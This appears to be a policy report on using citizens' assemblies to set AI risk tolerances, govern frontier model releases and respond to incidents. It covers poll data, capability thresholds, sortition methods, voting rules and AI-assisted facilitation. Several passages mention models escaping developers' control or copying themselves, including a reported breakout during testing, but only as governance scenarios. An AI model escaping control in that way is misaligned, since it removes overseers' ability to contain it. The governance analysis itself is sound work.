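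Wording also affects who seems most worried. In the AP-NORC poll, which asked about the development of AI, adults under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. In the January Fox News poll, which asked about its use, voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say that things were moving too fast. Opinion may have changed in the nine months between the surveys, but young people who often use AI could plausibly be relaxed about its use and anxious about how it will develop.

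Polls also show little agreement on who should act. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025 eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid advances meant to keep ahead of countries like China. Asked who should oversee AI, the same voters split almost evenly between the technology industry (28 per cent), state governments (26 per cent) and Congress (24 per cent). *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) finds that in American polling generally, most people want action but few agree on what should come first or whom to trust with it.

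Forums have given more specific answers than polls about who should govern AI. In the Swiss survey, 27 per cent of respondents did not know who should have the main responsibility, and no answer attracted more than 31 per cent. After four days, the assembly's members had agreed on a federal office to set strategy and an independent body to audit compliance. A legislator could draft a bill from that answer, but not from the survey results. The forty members could still be wrong about the best arrangement. It is also unclear how far their views changed, because they had all filled in the questionnaire but the assembly's report does not give their answers separately.

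People in a forum also spend days thinking about a subject that most voters rarely consider. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half said AI was moving too fast, yet AI came last among 13 issues they cared about. The poll was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had worked to defeat, so its sponsor would have hoped for a higher ranking. People may change their views more after learning about a subject if they had paid it little attention before, and a deliberative poll could check this by asking the AP-NORC question before and after deliberation. Even if the share answering "too fast" to that question fell by ten points, it would still be a majority.

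### Catastrophic risk and frontier releases

None of the four forums since 2025 was asked to decide how much catastrophic risk to accept, and none considered the release of a particular frontier model. Two exercises in 2023 came somewhat closer to these questions. The People's Panel on AI brought 11 people, chosen to reflect the population, to events held alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit, where catastrophic risk was a main theme. The panel called for a global body to govern AI that would include citizens, but it did not judge any particular system. The Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI had about 1,000 Americans rank the risks of AI. Participants chose between pairs of statements online, without the briefings and discussion of a forum, so the exercise was closer to a survey.

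Deliberating citizens have paid little attention to catastrophe, although the public is concerned about it. In the Swiss survey, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely worried that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than the share worried about job losses. Respondents could also choose up to two priorities for national policy, and the published shares imply that roughly 40 per cent chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI. Yet the assembly that followed made work one of its five main issues and did not make loss of control a separate issue. Its only proposal that deals with loss of control is the general call to limit autonomous decisions.

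The members partly chose the topics themselves, and they had only four days. Their choice may also have depended on what they heard. The talks covered the history and workings of AI, open models, Swiss projects, data security and regulation. The organisers' account of the programme lists no session devoted to catastrophic risk. It is hard for members to write a proposal about a model escaping its developers' control if they have never heard specialists explain how that might happen or why it is unlikely.

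Other forums have discussed AI without considering catastrophe. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 randomly selected Europeans gave the European Commission 23 recommendations after a three-month panel. The panel's topic was the resilience of democracy, and AI came up alongside social media, media literacy and crisis preparedness. In Britain, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare included deliberative research in its evidence, but only about that sector.

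A citizens' jury of about 20 Brussels residents considered an imaginary AI system that could do serious harm. The system would ration electricity during a brownout by deciding which households got power. The jurors ranked households, listed values and set out the conditions for enforcing those values. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes the jury as one of the very few, and possibly the only one, to consider a particular AI technology while it was still in development.

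Pop Stefanija and Heyman, who helped to prepare the jury, write that it gave people without technical training a real part in the ethical argument. They also acknowledge that the organisers had narrowed the problem in advance, and that the results risked repeating the general principles that experts already produce. The scenario assumed that AI agents would make the decisions, so the jurors' task was mainly to set the terms. South Australia's jurors, by contrast, could reject the nuclear waste plan outright, and they did. The forums on AI started from the question of how to use a technology that already existed or was on its way, so the fact that none of them recommended a ban is weak evidence that citizens would reject one.

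## Which parts of a release or containment decision can a forum take, and how fast?

A forum can say how much risk is acceptable and judge afterwards whether a company or government acted properly. It is poorly equipped to diagnose a technical incident and too slow to choose the first response. A decision to release or contain a model can involve all four tasks, so it helps to ask which of them citizens would take on.

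| Task | Example of a question | Time usually available | What a forum could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting values and risk tolerance | How much danger is worth accepting for a model's benefits? | Months | A recommended level of risk |
| Diagnosing an incident | How did the model reach the internet, and has it copied itself? | Hours or days | A standard of proof, set beforehand |
| Choosing an emergency response | Should the company cut network access or stop all training? | Hours or days | Limits on what anyone may do, set beforehand |
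| Reviewing what institutions did | Did the company restart training too early? | Months | A published judgement |

Setting a risk tolerance suits citizens because it depends on values and because a forum can do it before any incident, when nobody is waiting for the answer. Reviewing a decision afterwards suits them for similar reasons. Investigators have usually established most of the facts by then, and members can compare what an institution did with what the public had a right to expect. A forum reviewing OpenAI's September pause could ask whether the company should have announced the restart beforehand instead of three weeks later. Members would need to see what the company knew when it decided to restart, because in hindsight a reckless restart that happened to go well will look prudent.

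Diagnosis requires people who can read server logs, and they may have only hours. It can also require secrecy. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown software flaws during the pause, and describing those flaws to a hundred citizens before the company had patched them would have added to the danger. Emergency response is harder to classify. Someone has to decide quickly, but shutting down a service that millions of people use is an exercise of power that needs public authority.

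Diagnosis also involves value judgements, so the division in the table is only approximate. Suppose engineers see odd network traffic and estimate that a model has escaped with probability p. A false alarm would do harm F, and missing a real escape would do harm M. To minimise expected harm, they should raise the alarm when p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M). The threshold is 1 per cent if a missed escape would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and 10 per cent if it would be nine times as bad.

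Engineers can estimate the probability p, but weighing the harm of a false alarm (F) against the harm of a missed escape (M) is a value judgement of the kind Rudner described. If nobody has made that judgement in advance, the engineer on duty has to make it. Her employer would bear the losses from a false alarm, while outsiders would bear much of the harm from a missed escape. A forum can correct for this imbalance by setting the standard of proof beforehand and leaving the diagnosis to engineers.

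### From risk tolerance to capability threshold

An engineer deciding whether to release a model can't directly apply a risk tolerance such as one catastrophe in 100,000 years. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how to turn such a tolerance into a capability threshold. Someone first states a risk threshold as a likelihood and a severity of harm. Analysts then build a risk model of how a system's abilities could lead to that harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold unless the company added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold. Companies use the capability threshold from day to day because they can test for an ability more reliably than they can estimate a risk.

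Here is an example with invented numbers. Citizens decide that a model may add at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack. Security analysts expect 20 serious attempts a year. Dividing the permitted risk by the number of attempts gives the most that the model may add to each attempt's chance of success:

1/100,000 ÷ 20 = 1/2,000,000

Suppose the risk model assumes that the AI system helps with only one stage of an attack, making the weapon, and that an attacker who gets past this stage has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing the rest. The system may then raise the chance of getting past the weapon-making stage by at most 1 in 2,000. If safeguards kept nine out of ten attackers from getting any help, the limit for the remaining attackers would be 1 in 200. The capability threshold is the level of skill at which the system would reach the limit. Testers could look for it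 by comparing people who work with and without the system, but probably no one can measure such small differences.

Only the first number in this calculation comes from the citizens. If analysts revised their estimate from 20 attempts a year to 200, the permitted increase per attempt would fall to 1 in 20,000,000, although the citizens had not changed their minds. This lets specialists update the capability threshold without recalling the forum. It also gives them considerable hidden influence, because choosing a cautious estimate over a middling one can move the threshold as much as a change in the citizens' tolerance would. A forum should therefore say how cautious the estimates have to be. Koessler and colleagues treat the handling of uncertainty as one of three value trade-offs in setting a threshold, along with how to weigh harms against benefits and how far to count the cost of safety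 measures.

Citizens also need to say whether their limit applies to each model, each company or the whole industry. If ten companies each released a model whose risk reached the limit, and the risks added together, the yearly chance of an attack would be about 1 in 10,000. US regulators faced a similar problem with rocket launches. According to Koessler and colleagues, they used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three.

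The relative size of an increase in risk also depends on the baseline. If each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, adding 1 in 2 million raises that chance by only 0.5% in relative terms. If the chance was 1 in 10 million, the same addition makes success six times as likely. The added danger is the same in both cases, so Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms. They also point out that nobody has settled whether the baseline should include competitors' existing models. If it does, each company can use its competitors' reckless releases to excuse its own.

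Other industries have set levels of acceptable risk, but those levels vary widely. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits in different industries and countries range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, a hundred-thousandfold difference. Some of that variation may reflect different benefits or what engineers can achieve. Still, a forum that chose a number for AI would not be overruling an established technical standard, because none exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) includes setting criteria for acceptable risk among the stages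 of risk management that still have unresolved problems.

Koessler and colleagues want thresholds of this kind to inform decisions but not determine them, at least until risk estimates improve. They regard regulators as the most legitimate choice to set the thresholds. A forum could recommend a level of tolerable risk, which the regulator would turn into a threshold or reject with reasons.

### Who sets the level now

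Government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, according to Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*. AI companies mostly decide this for themselves and seldom explain how. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They used 65 criteria they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None of the companies documented a process for setting its risk tolerance, and almost all scored 0 per cent on seeking public input or other outside guidance about that tolerance. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent for referring to research and to information shared through industry forums, neither of which involves the public.

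The frameworks also omit the number with which the worked example began, the acceptable probability of a severe harm. xAI names a harm of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither company says how probable such a harm could be before it became unacceptable, and no company in the assessment combined severity with probability. Outsiders therefore cannot work out whether a company's capability thresholds are strict enough, even by the company's own standards.

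Some companies also tie their safeguards to what their rivals do. The Anthropic policy in the assessment stated that the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. A risk tolerance set by citizens would not loosen in this way, provided they had also fixed the baseline for measuring risk.

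Stelling and colleagues looked only at published frameworks, so they may have missed public consultation that a company did not record there. Some of the frameworks have since changed. Anthropic, for example, issued a new version of its policy in February 2026. Three of the 12 companies (Meta, Microsoft and Cohere) helped sponsor the November 2025 forum on AI agents, so they evidently know how to consult citizens, though they have not done so about catastrophic risk.

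These private choices are starting to have legal effects. A California law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. The state can thus hold a company to a level of risk that no public body chose. In late 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). The experts generally agreed that several groups should set thresholds together, rather than companies or governments alone, but they did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold.

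### Months against days

Speed matters little when a forum is setting a tolerance, but a great deal once a company has stopped training. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, while even South Korea's quick reactor forum took three months. *Public participation in crisis policymaking* (Mouter, Hernandez and Itten, 2021) gives slower examples. Ireland's assembly took more than a year to produce its final recommendations on abortion, and France's climate convention lasted six months. A US project on controlling pandemic influenza took eight months from the start of planning to the final report, although the face-to-face discussions took only one month.

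The influenza project suggests that discussion is not the main cause of delay. Organisers have to recruit a representative group and find experts with different perspectives, which Mouter and colleagues consider the biggest logistical task. They can do much of this before an emergency. Members still need time to learn, and if organisers shortened that part, the result would be close to an opinion poll.

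### The Dutch lockdown consultation

Many more people can answer quickly if they do not have to meet. In April 2020, when the Dutch government was considering how to relax its first COVID-19 lockdown, Mouter and colleagues at Delft University of Technology put the choice to the public online. They began designing the consultation with officials on 9 April, collected answers from 29 April to 4 May and delivered the final results on 6 May, four weeks after they began.

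Participants saw eight ways to relax the lockdown, such as allowing visits to nursing homes or reopening bars and restaurants. Each came with estimates of its effects on deaths, lasting injuries, household incomes and pressure on the health system. Participants could recommend any combination that raised this pressure by no more than 50 per cent. The website warned them that an increase above 25 per cent would overstretch the system, and one above 40 per cent would seriously overstretch it. The researchers showed different participants different estimates to calculate how much weight people gave to each effect.

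The participants were 3,358 people drawn from a commercial survey panel to match the Dutch population in age and gender, and 26,293 volunteers. On average, the volunteers recommended measures that would raise pressure on the health system by 32 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for the panel. More volunteers supported reopening bars, restaurants and entertainment than opposed it, whereas 45 per cent of the panel opposed it and 20 per cent supported it. In Britain's debate on GM crops, too, the people who chose to take part held different views from a recruited sample.

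The answers implied that people valued preventing 100 deaths among those under 70 as much as preventing 168 among those over 70. A risk tolerance depends on comparisons like this, which surveys rarely obtain. But the figure of 168 is imprecise. If the two underlying estimates are independent, their published standard errors give a range of about 90 to 250, so the data are compatible with people valuing both groups equally. Volunteers also supplied nearly nine in ten of the answers.

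Participants more clearly rejected a proposal by several scientists to lift all restrictions in the northern provinces, where there were few infections and testing and tracing could keep the numbers low. Many thought that people would travel north and spread the virus, and almost as many objected that treating regions differently would undermine solidarity. The proposal made epidemiological sense, but it also involved a judgement about fairness.

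On 6 May the government announced that it would start with trades that involve close contact, such as tattooing and osteopathy, which was the option participants recommended most often. Officials had received draft results from the consultation only two days earlier, and Mouter and colleagues do not know whether these influenced the decision. About 80 per cent of participants thought the method was a good way to involve citizens in the decision, but 69 per cent thought experts' advice should carry more weight than theirs, and 5 per cent thought the reverse. Only 18 per cent said that taking part would make them more likely to follow the rules.

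The consultation is weaker than a forum in that participants read the information alone and could not question an expert or hear one another's reasons. Mouter and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with a small forum choosing the options beforehand and turning the results into recommendations afterwards. This could work for AI. Design took 20 of the 27 days in the Netherlands, and a forum could prepare much of the material before an incident, perhaps on which functions of a suspended model the company should restore first. Estimating what each option would do would be harder. Dutch epidemiologists could at least give orders of magnitude, but there may be nobody who can do the same for a model that has just behaved unexpectedly.

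### Acting in time

The most promising remedy for a forum's slowness is to agree limits on emergency action in advance. The forum would recommend what evidence justifies a restriction, what the company or officials may then do and for how long, and when they must tell the public. For example, it might recommend that a company cut a model's internet access as soon as the probability of an escape reaches 1 per cent, suspend training for up to 14 days and notify a regulator within 24 hours. The FRONTIER Act would let the US commerce secretary act against an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a forum could help Congress define that phrase before anyone had to apply it. The limits could follow the structure of Britain's two nuclear thresholds, with an automatic stop above the upper level and officials using their judgement between the two.

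Unforeseen incidents are the main difficulty. A forum that met in early 2026 might have written careful rules about releasing models and none about models that break out during testing, as OpenAI's did in July. Broader wording would cover more cases but constrain officials less. Stelling and colleagues found this problem in company frameworks, most of which use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. A reasonable compromise is to leave the technical means open but set strict rules on how long an emergency measure can last and who must be told about it, since those rules can apply whatever caused the emergency.

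A standing panel could handle questions that the limits leave open, such as whether to extend a two-week pause to six weeks. Organisers would recruit and brief the members beforehand, so the panel could meet online within days. But people who are available at 48 hours' notice are not typical, and carers and shift workers would need pay and a legal right to time off, as jurors do. Members who serve for a long time gradually become insiders, which strengthens Lafont's objection that they no longer think like the people they represent. Long service also gives companies time to lobby them. Rotation would reduce both problems. A panel of 120 that replaced 40 members every four months would keep each person for a year and always have 80 with some experience. A panel with three days to decide would still depend heavily on whoever assembled the evidence, so its decisions should be short-lived and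 open to review.

The remaining option is to let officials act at once but have the restriction lapse on a fixed date unless a forum renews it. This addresses many commentators' worry that "temporary" COVID-19 powers would outlast the emergency. The deadline must leave the forum enough time to decide. Ninety days would be just enough on the South Korean timetable but far too short for a forum like the US influenza project, unless a standing panel already existed. The forum could veto a restriction by not renewing it, so a legislature should be able to overrule the forum.

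Automatic expiry favours whoever wants the restriction to end. A company could hand over evidence late and wait for the deadline, although the law could pause the countdown until it complied. A tied vote would also end the restriction, however dangerous the model was. This is tolerable for a service that the company can switch off again, because a mistake can be corrected. But a restriction on publishing a model's weights should continue by default, because nobody can recall the copies. The law should then require the government to convene a forum by a fixed date, so that officials could not prolong the restriction by never convening one.

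## How should a forum on a high-stakes AI decision be designed?

A law can oblige a government to convene a forum by a fixed date, but someone still has to choose the members, word the question and decide how many votes a recommendation needs. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 1,000 deliberative forums worldwide, so organisers have plenty of experience with these choices, but much less with decisions in which a company could lose billions of dollars and would have good reason to search the process for flaws.

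### Selecting the members

Usually only 2 to 5 per cent of people invited to take part agree, according to *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020). Equality by Lot's *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (2017) reports rates from 1 to about 6 per cent, while The Living Library's *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality* gives an average of 15 per cent, so the figure depends heavily on which forums one counts.

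People who accept an invitation to a forum are not typical of the public. Members of Lisbon's citizens' assembly, which did not use quotas, were more likely to have white-collar jobs and had more formal education than the city's population, according to *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* Volunteers also differ from the public in ideology (*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, 2025) and personality. *Representative Personalities?* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024) reports an Austrian field experiment in which a standard invitation attracted people who were unrepresentative in how much control they believed they had over what happened to them. Someone who thinks AI companies will do as they like has little reason to give up several weekends, so a forum on AI could easily miss that view.

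Organisers can correct some of the imbalance when they send invitations, as Climate Assembly UK did by sending a fifth of its letters to the poorest postcodes. They correct more of it with quotas, which set a minimum and maximum number of members from each group. For a panel of 100 in Wisconsin, for example, *Alternates, Assemble!* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) suggests 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters.

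Quotas give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose eight graduates and two non-graduates volunteer for a panel of four, and half the population has a degree, so the quota requires two of each. Each graduate then has a 25 per cent chance of a seat, while both non-graduates are certain to get one. Drawing four names at random without a quota would give everybody a 40 per cent chance, but one time in three the panel would have no non-graduates. A quota of exactly one non-graduate would bring the chances closer together, at 37.5 per cent for graduates and 50 per cent for non-graduates, but the panel would then have half as many non-graduates as it needs to match the population.

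Real forums have several overlapping quotas, so organisers use software to select the panel. Older programs added one person at a time and avoided anyone who seemed likely to break a quota later. They usually found a valid panel but did not control each volunteer's chance of selection. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, tested one such program on data from ten real forums. In nine of them, it gave some volunteers almost no chance, typically people with several over-represented characteristics. In the largest, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places. The average chance was 6.4 per cent, but the lowest was at most 0.03 per cent.

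Their own algorithm, Leximin, assigns probabilities to a set of panels that meet the quotas, so that the volunteer least likely to be selected has as high a chance as possible. It then raises the second-lowest chance as far as it can without reducing the lowest, and so on. A random draw using these probabilities picks the panel. In the forum with 1,727 volunteers, this raised the lowest chance to 2.6 per cent. In the ten-person example, the lowest chance stays at 25 per cent because the quota fixes it.

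Leximin usually spreads its probabilities over only a few panels, so some volunteers may always be selected together and others never. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) proposes choosing among all panels that satisfy the quotas, with equal probability. This is equivalent to repeatedly drawing a panel at random until one meets the quotas, but the paper's algorithm is fast enough to use. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems and tended to produce panels with more varied combinations of characteristics. Such variety matters because separate quotas for women and for young people do not guarantee that a panel includes any young women. However, individuals' chances of selection are less equal than under Leximin.

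A public draw would help a forum on AI defend itself against accusations of rigging. For a forum in Michigan, the organisers turned Leximin's output into 1,000 equally likely panels, numbered 000 to 999, and drew three digits from lottery machines to select one. Volunteers could look up how many of the panels they were on. Experiments on real data in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, 2021) found that such lotteries can be both fair and transparent.

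Organisers also have to decide which characteristics need quotas. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, asked people in Britain which of two imaginary assembly members would represent them better. Party and concern about climate change generally mattered more to respondents than age, gender or other demographic traits. The researchers then drew panels of 40 from 1,151 respondents to see whether the usual demographic quotas would also balance climate concern. These quotas misallocated almost four of the 40 seats by level of concern, about as many as a purely random draw. Adding party quotas barely helped, but a direct quota on climate concern cut the error to between one and two seats.

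This is a good argument for a quota on attitudes to AI. A panel that matched the AP-NORC poll would start with a majority who thought AI was developing too fast. That majority would reflect the public's, though a developer might still complain about it. A more serious problem is that organisers cannot check opinions the way they can check diplomas. In the ten-person example, a graduate who pretended to have no degree would raise her chance of selection from 25 to 67 per cent, since she would be one of three people competing for two places. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) notes that Leximin protects the lowest chances, and that capping the highest instead often leaves many volunteers with no chance. Organisers can at least ask about attitudes before volunteers learn which answers are scarce.

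A balanced panel can become unbalanced when people drop out. Assos and colleagues examined 25 North American assemblies and found that young people, racial minorities, and people with little education or less permanent housing were more likely to drop out. Organisers therefore keep alternates, and some pay an entire duplicate panel to attend the first day. Longer forums also need replacements later. A British panel on energy demand, which had quotas for climate concern and political views, had to recruit seven new members partway through, according to *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026).

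### How many members?

Quotas guarantee places only for groups that organisers have thought of, so a forum also needs enough members to be likely to include other groups by chance. In a decision about a model with hacking abilities, for example, organisers might overlook victims of online fraud. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the population, the probability that a random panel of 40 has nobody from it is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. With 100 members, it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

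A larger forum gives each member less time to speak. If everyone spoke for an equal time in a one-hour plenary session, each of 40 members would have 90 seconds and each of 100 would have 36. Small groups solve this problem, but some may include no one from a small minority. If a forum has five minority members and a dozen discussion groups, at least seven groups will not hear from them unless organisers reshuffle the tables.

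Organisers could also divide 100 members into two panels of 50 that consider the same question separately. If both panels reached the same verdict, the result would be harder to attribute to one persuasive member or an unlucky draw. If they disagreed, the sponsor would learn something useful about how firm the public's judgement was, but would have no verdict to act on.

### The question and the default

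The obvious question about a new model is "should this model be released?" It allows members to refuse, and everyone can understand the answer. But it hides the middle ground. Suppose 100 members rank three options as follows:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Full release | Restricted release | No release |
| 10 | Restricted release | Full release | No release |
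| 15 | Restricted release | No release | Full release |
| 40 | No release | Restricted release | Full release |

If "released" means full release, the forum votes 55 to 45 against releasing the model. Yet a restricted release would beat full release by 65 to 35 and no release by 60 to 40. The yes-or-no question therefore leads to an outcome that three-fifths of the members would trade for a restricted release.

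"Under what conditions should this model be released?" brings out the middle option but assumes that some release is acceptable. The 40 members who would prefer no release cannot answer it honestly, and may propose conditions that nobody could meet. Snohomish County's assembly had a similar difficulty, since it could decide how the county used AI but not whether it did. Adding "if any" after "conditions" fixes most of the problem. South Australia's jury was asked a question that allowed it to answer "never", and it did. An open question takes longer to answer and can produce conditions so vague that a company could claim to have met them, so members need time to turn "adequate safeguards" into something an inspector could check.

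The mandate also has to state what happens if the forum does not reach a decision. Suppose 55 of 100 members favour release and a verdict needs 60 votes. The model stays restricted if release requires the forum's approval, but the company can release it if release is allowed unless the forum objects. Whoever sets the default can determine the outcome of any close vote.

Defaults can influence what people choose as well as how organisers count the votes. In a 2003 experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, 42 per cent of respondents agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt in, compared with 82 per cent when they had to opt out. Members who have deliberated for weeks are probably harder to sway than people filling in a form, but a briefing that calls one option "the current plan" could still give it an advantage.

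*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes levels of authority that an organisation can give a forum. At the lowest, the forum only informs the decision-maker. At the next, its decision takes effect unless the decision-maker amends or vetoes it through a procedure fixed beforehand. The paper gives model releases as an example of what a company might place at this level. Above that, the decision is binding, but it can expire after, say, two years or once a model passes a particular test. Expiry limits the damage from a badly informed decision. Ovadya and colleagues warn against giving a forum more power than the quality of its process justifies, because such a decision could then be binding.

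### Evidence and witnesses

Few forum members will know how a frontier model works, so whoever writes the briefing has considerable power. An oversight group whose members disagree with one another can limit that power. For a decision about a restricted release, the group might include the developer, a critic of the developer, an independent security specialist and someone from an organisation that wants access. Giving each of them a veto would let one member stall the forum by refusing to approve anything, while majority voting would let three members outvote the fourth throughout the briefing. A workable compromise is to agree on the undisputed facts and print competing accounts of the rest side by side, much as South Korea's forum did.

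Balancing the testimony can also mislead members. If nine in ten specialists agree on a technical point, giving each side half the time will make the question look more open than it is. Members still need to hear the minority view, because majorities of experts are sometimes wrong. The briefing can state how expert opinion divides and what evidence shows this, and both sides can then make their case. In a forum on AI, members should also learn who has paid each witness, since many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them. Some evidence may be confidential and need separate safeguards.

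Organisers should divide time among the disputed questions rather than among witnesses. This might have prevented the imbalance over the financial model in South Australia. The oversight group could choose most of the witnesses before the forum starts and leave a quarter of the time for witnesses whom members request. Members need witness biographies and a few days to choose, and organisers should publish in advance what they will do if the choices are lopsided.

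One study suggests that forum members should read the briefing alone before they meet. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) asked 43 people without technical training to decide whether an Austrian employment agency should use an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work. Participants could choose from 36 short answers to questions about the algorithm's data, workings, use and context. Twelve people worked alone, and the rest discussed the case in eight groups. The groups used the material to reach a shared understanding and find arguments on both sides. People working alone studied it in more depth and did better on the tasks, but missed having others to talk to. The study was small, and its evidence came mainly from interviews.

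### Votes and dissent

A simple majority treats every member equally and usually produces a result, but a narrow majority in a sample is weak evidence of what an informed public would support. If an informed public were evenly split on a restriction, a randomly selected forum of 100 would produce 60 or more votes for it about 3 per cent of the time. In a forum of 40, the chance of reaching 60 per cent (24 votes) would be about 13 per cent. To keep the chance near 3 per cent, the smaller forum would need to require 26 or 27 votes, roughly two-thirds. The risk grows with the number of proposals. A forum of 40 that voted on 50 proposals that split the public evenly would be expected to give six or seven of them at least 60 per cent support. These figures assume that members vote independently.

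Supermajority rules reduce such accidents but block many proposals that the public would support. Under Snohomish County's 80 per cent rule, with 29 people voting, a proposal with 70 per cent support among an informed public would have passed only about 9 per cent of the time. The rule gives the sponsor a short list of very popular recommendations, which may be what a county council wants. On a contested release, it would usually leave the default in place. A threshold of 60 per cent seems a better compromise for a forum of 100.

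A minority report is worth publishing because it can show what the dissenting members want, which a single percentage doesn't. If 62 of 100 members support a restricted release, the other 38 may want no release, full release or just a different date, and a legislator would respond differently to each. Developers and campaigners will quote whichever report suits them, but they would probably find the disagreement anyway. A secret final ballot is also worth having because it protects members from the sort of pressure that some South Australian jurors reported.

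### Facilitation, human and automated

Some members of a forum may speak much less than others even when everyone has an equal vote. In an American experiment with 94 groups of five, Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker found that women who were outnumbered spoke for much less than their share of the time when groups decided by majority. The gap largely disappeared when decisions had to be unanimous, presumably because the group then needed everyone's agreement. Unanimity is impractical for a forum on AI because one member could block any decision. Facilitators therefore have to draw out the quieter members.

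Discussion can also push people towards extremes. Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie had people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change and other issues in like-minded groups from their own city, with no facilitator or balanced briefing. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä later found that like-minded groups in Finland discussing immigration did not polarise in this way when they had facilitators and rules for discussion.

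Seating plans can help to mix opinions at each table. If 64 of 100 members think AI is developing too fast and members are seated at random at a dozen tables of about eight, roughly two tables will have at most one person who thinks otherwise. Organisers who have already recorded members' attitudes for the quotas can easily use them to plan the seating.

Good facilitators are scarce and expensive, so some organisers want AI to do part of the work. Stanford's online platform already uses an automated moderator, which manages the speaking queue, limits turns and prompts people who have been silent. A language model can also draft the group's conclusions. In experiments published in 2024, a team mainly from Google DeepMind had participants write their opinions on a political question. A model drafted a statement for the group, participants criticised it, and the model revised it. Participants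 preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. However, the human mediators were other participants, so the result does not show that the model was better than a professional. Participants also exchanged views through the model, not directly with one another.

In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, members of the same team (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) think AI could make it easier to combine wide participation, political equality and serious discussion, which tend to conflict. But they conclude that this still depends on technical, theoretical and empirical advances.

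Chwalisz and colleagues distinguish uses of AI that strengthen people's ability to deliberate from uses that replace it. Live translation lets members understand each other directly, and a tool can point out a strong objection that members have ignored as they move towards consensus. But when a model summarises a discussion and presents the result to members as "what you said", it can distance them from their own conclusions, an effect practitioners compare to a "layer of plastic wrap". Automatic summaries save hours of work, so the temptation to use them will be greatest in forums with a deadline.

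Using AI to moderate a forum about AI adds a conflict of interest. The company that made the summarising model might also make the product under consideration, or be a rival that would gain from a restriction. A summary could weaken the case against AI without anyone intending it, for example by turning "this frightens me" into "some members raised concerns". Members may also judge AI by how well the tool performs, becoming more relaxed about AI if the tool impresses them and less so if they catch it making mistakes. Chwalisz and colleagues warn that introducing AI where people distrust it can undermine trust in the whole process. Members who came to argue for a restriction would have particular reason to object.

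It is safest to have people run the discussions and write the conclusions, and to use software only for transcripts and translation. Organisers who need more help could choose a model from a developer with no stake in the decision, run it on their own computers and have members approve every summary. They could also have a person take notes at some tables and compare those notes with the model's to find missing objections.

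### Cost and time

Climate Assembly UK had a budget of £520,000, or about £4,800 for each of its 108 members. France's climate convention cost about €5.4 million, or €36,000 for each of its 150 members. Payments to members are usually a small part of the total. Payments in Snohomish County came to about $20,000 if all 40 original members received the full $500, and those in South Australia came to about A$164,000 for 328 jurors. Venues, travel, staff and recruitment cost more, and so would the security specialists needed for a forum on AI.

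A 2020 OECD review found that citizens' assemblies met for 18.8 days on average, spread over 47 weeks. Citizens' juries and similar panels averaged 4.1 days over five weeks. A decision about one model is closer to a jury's usual work, but the technical material would justify more than four days.

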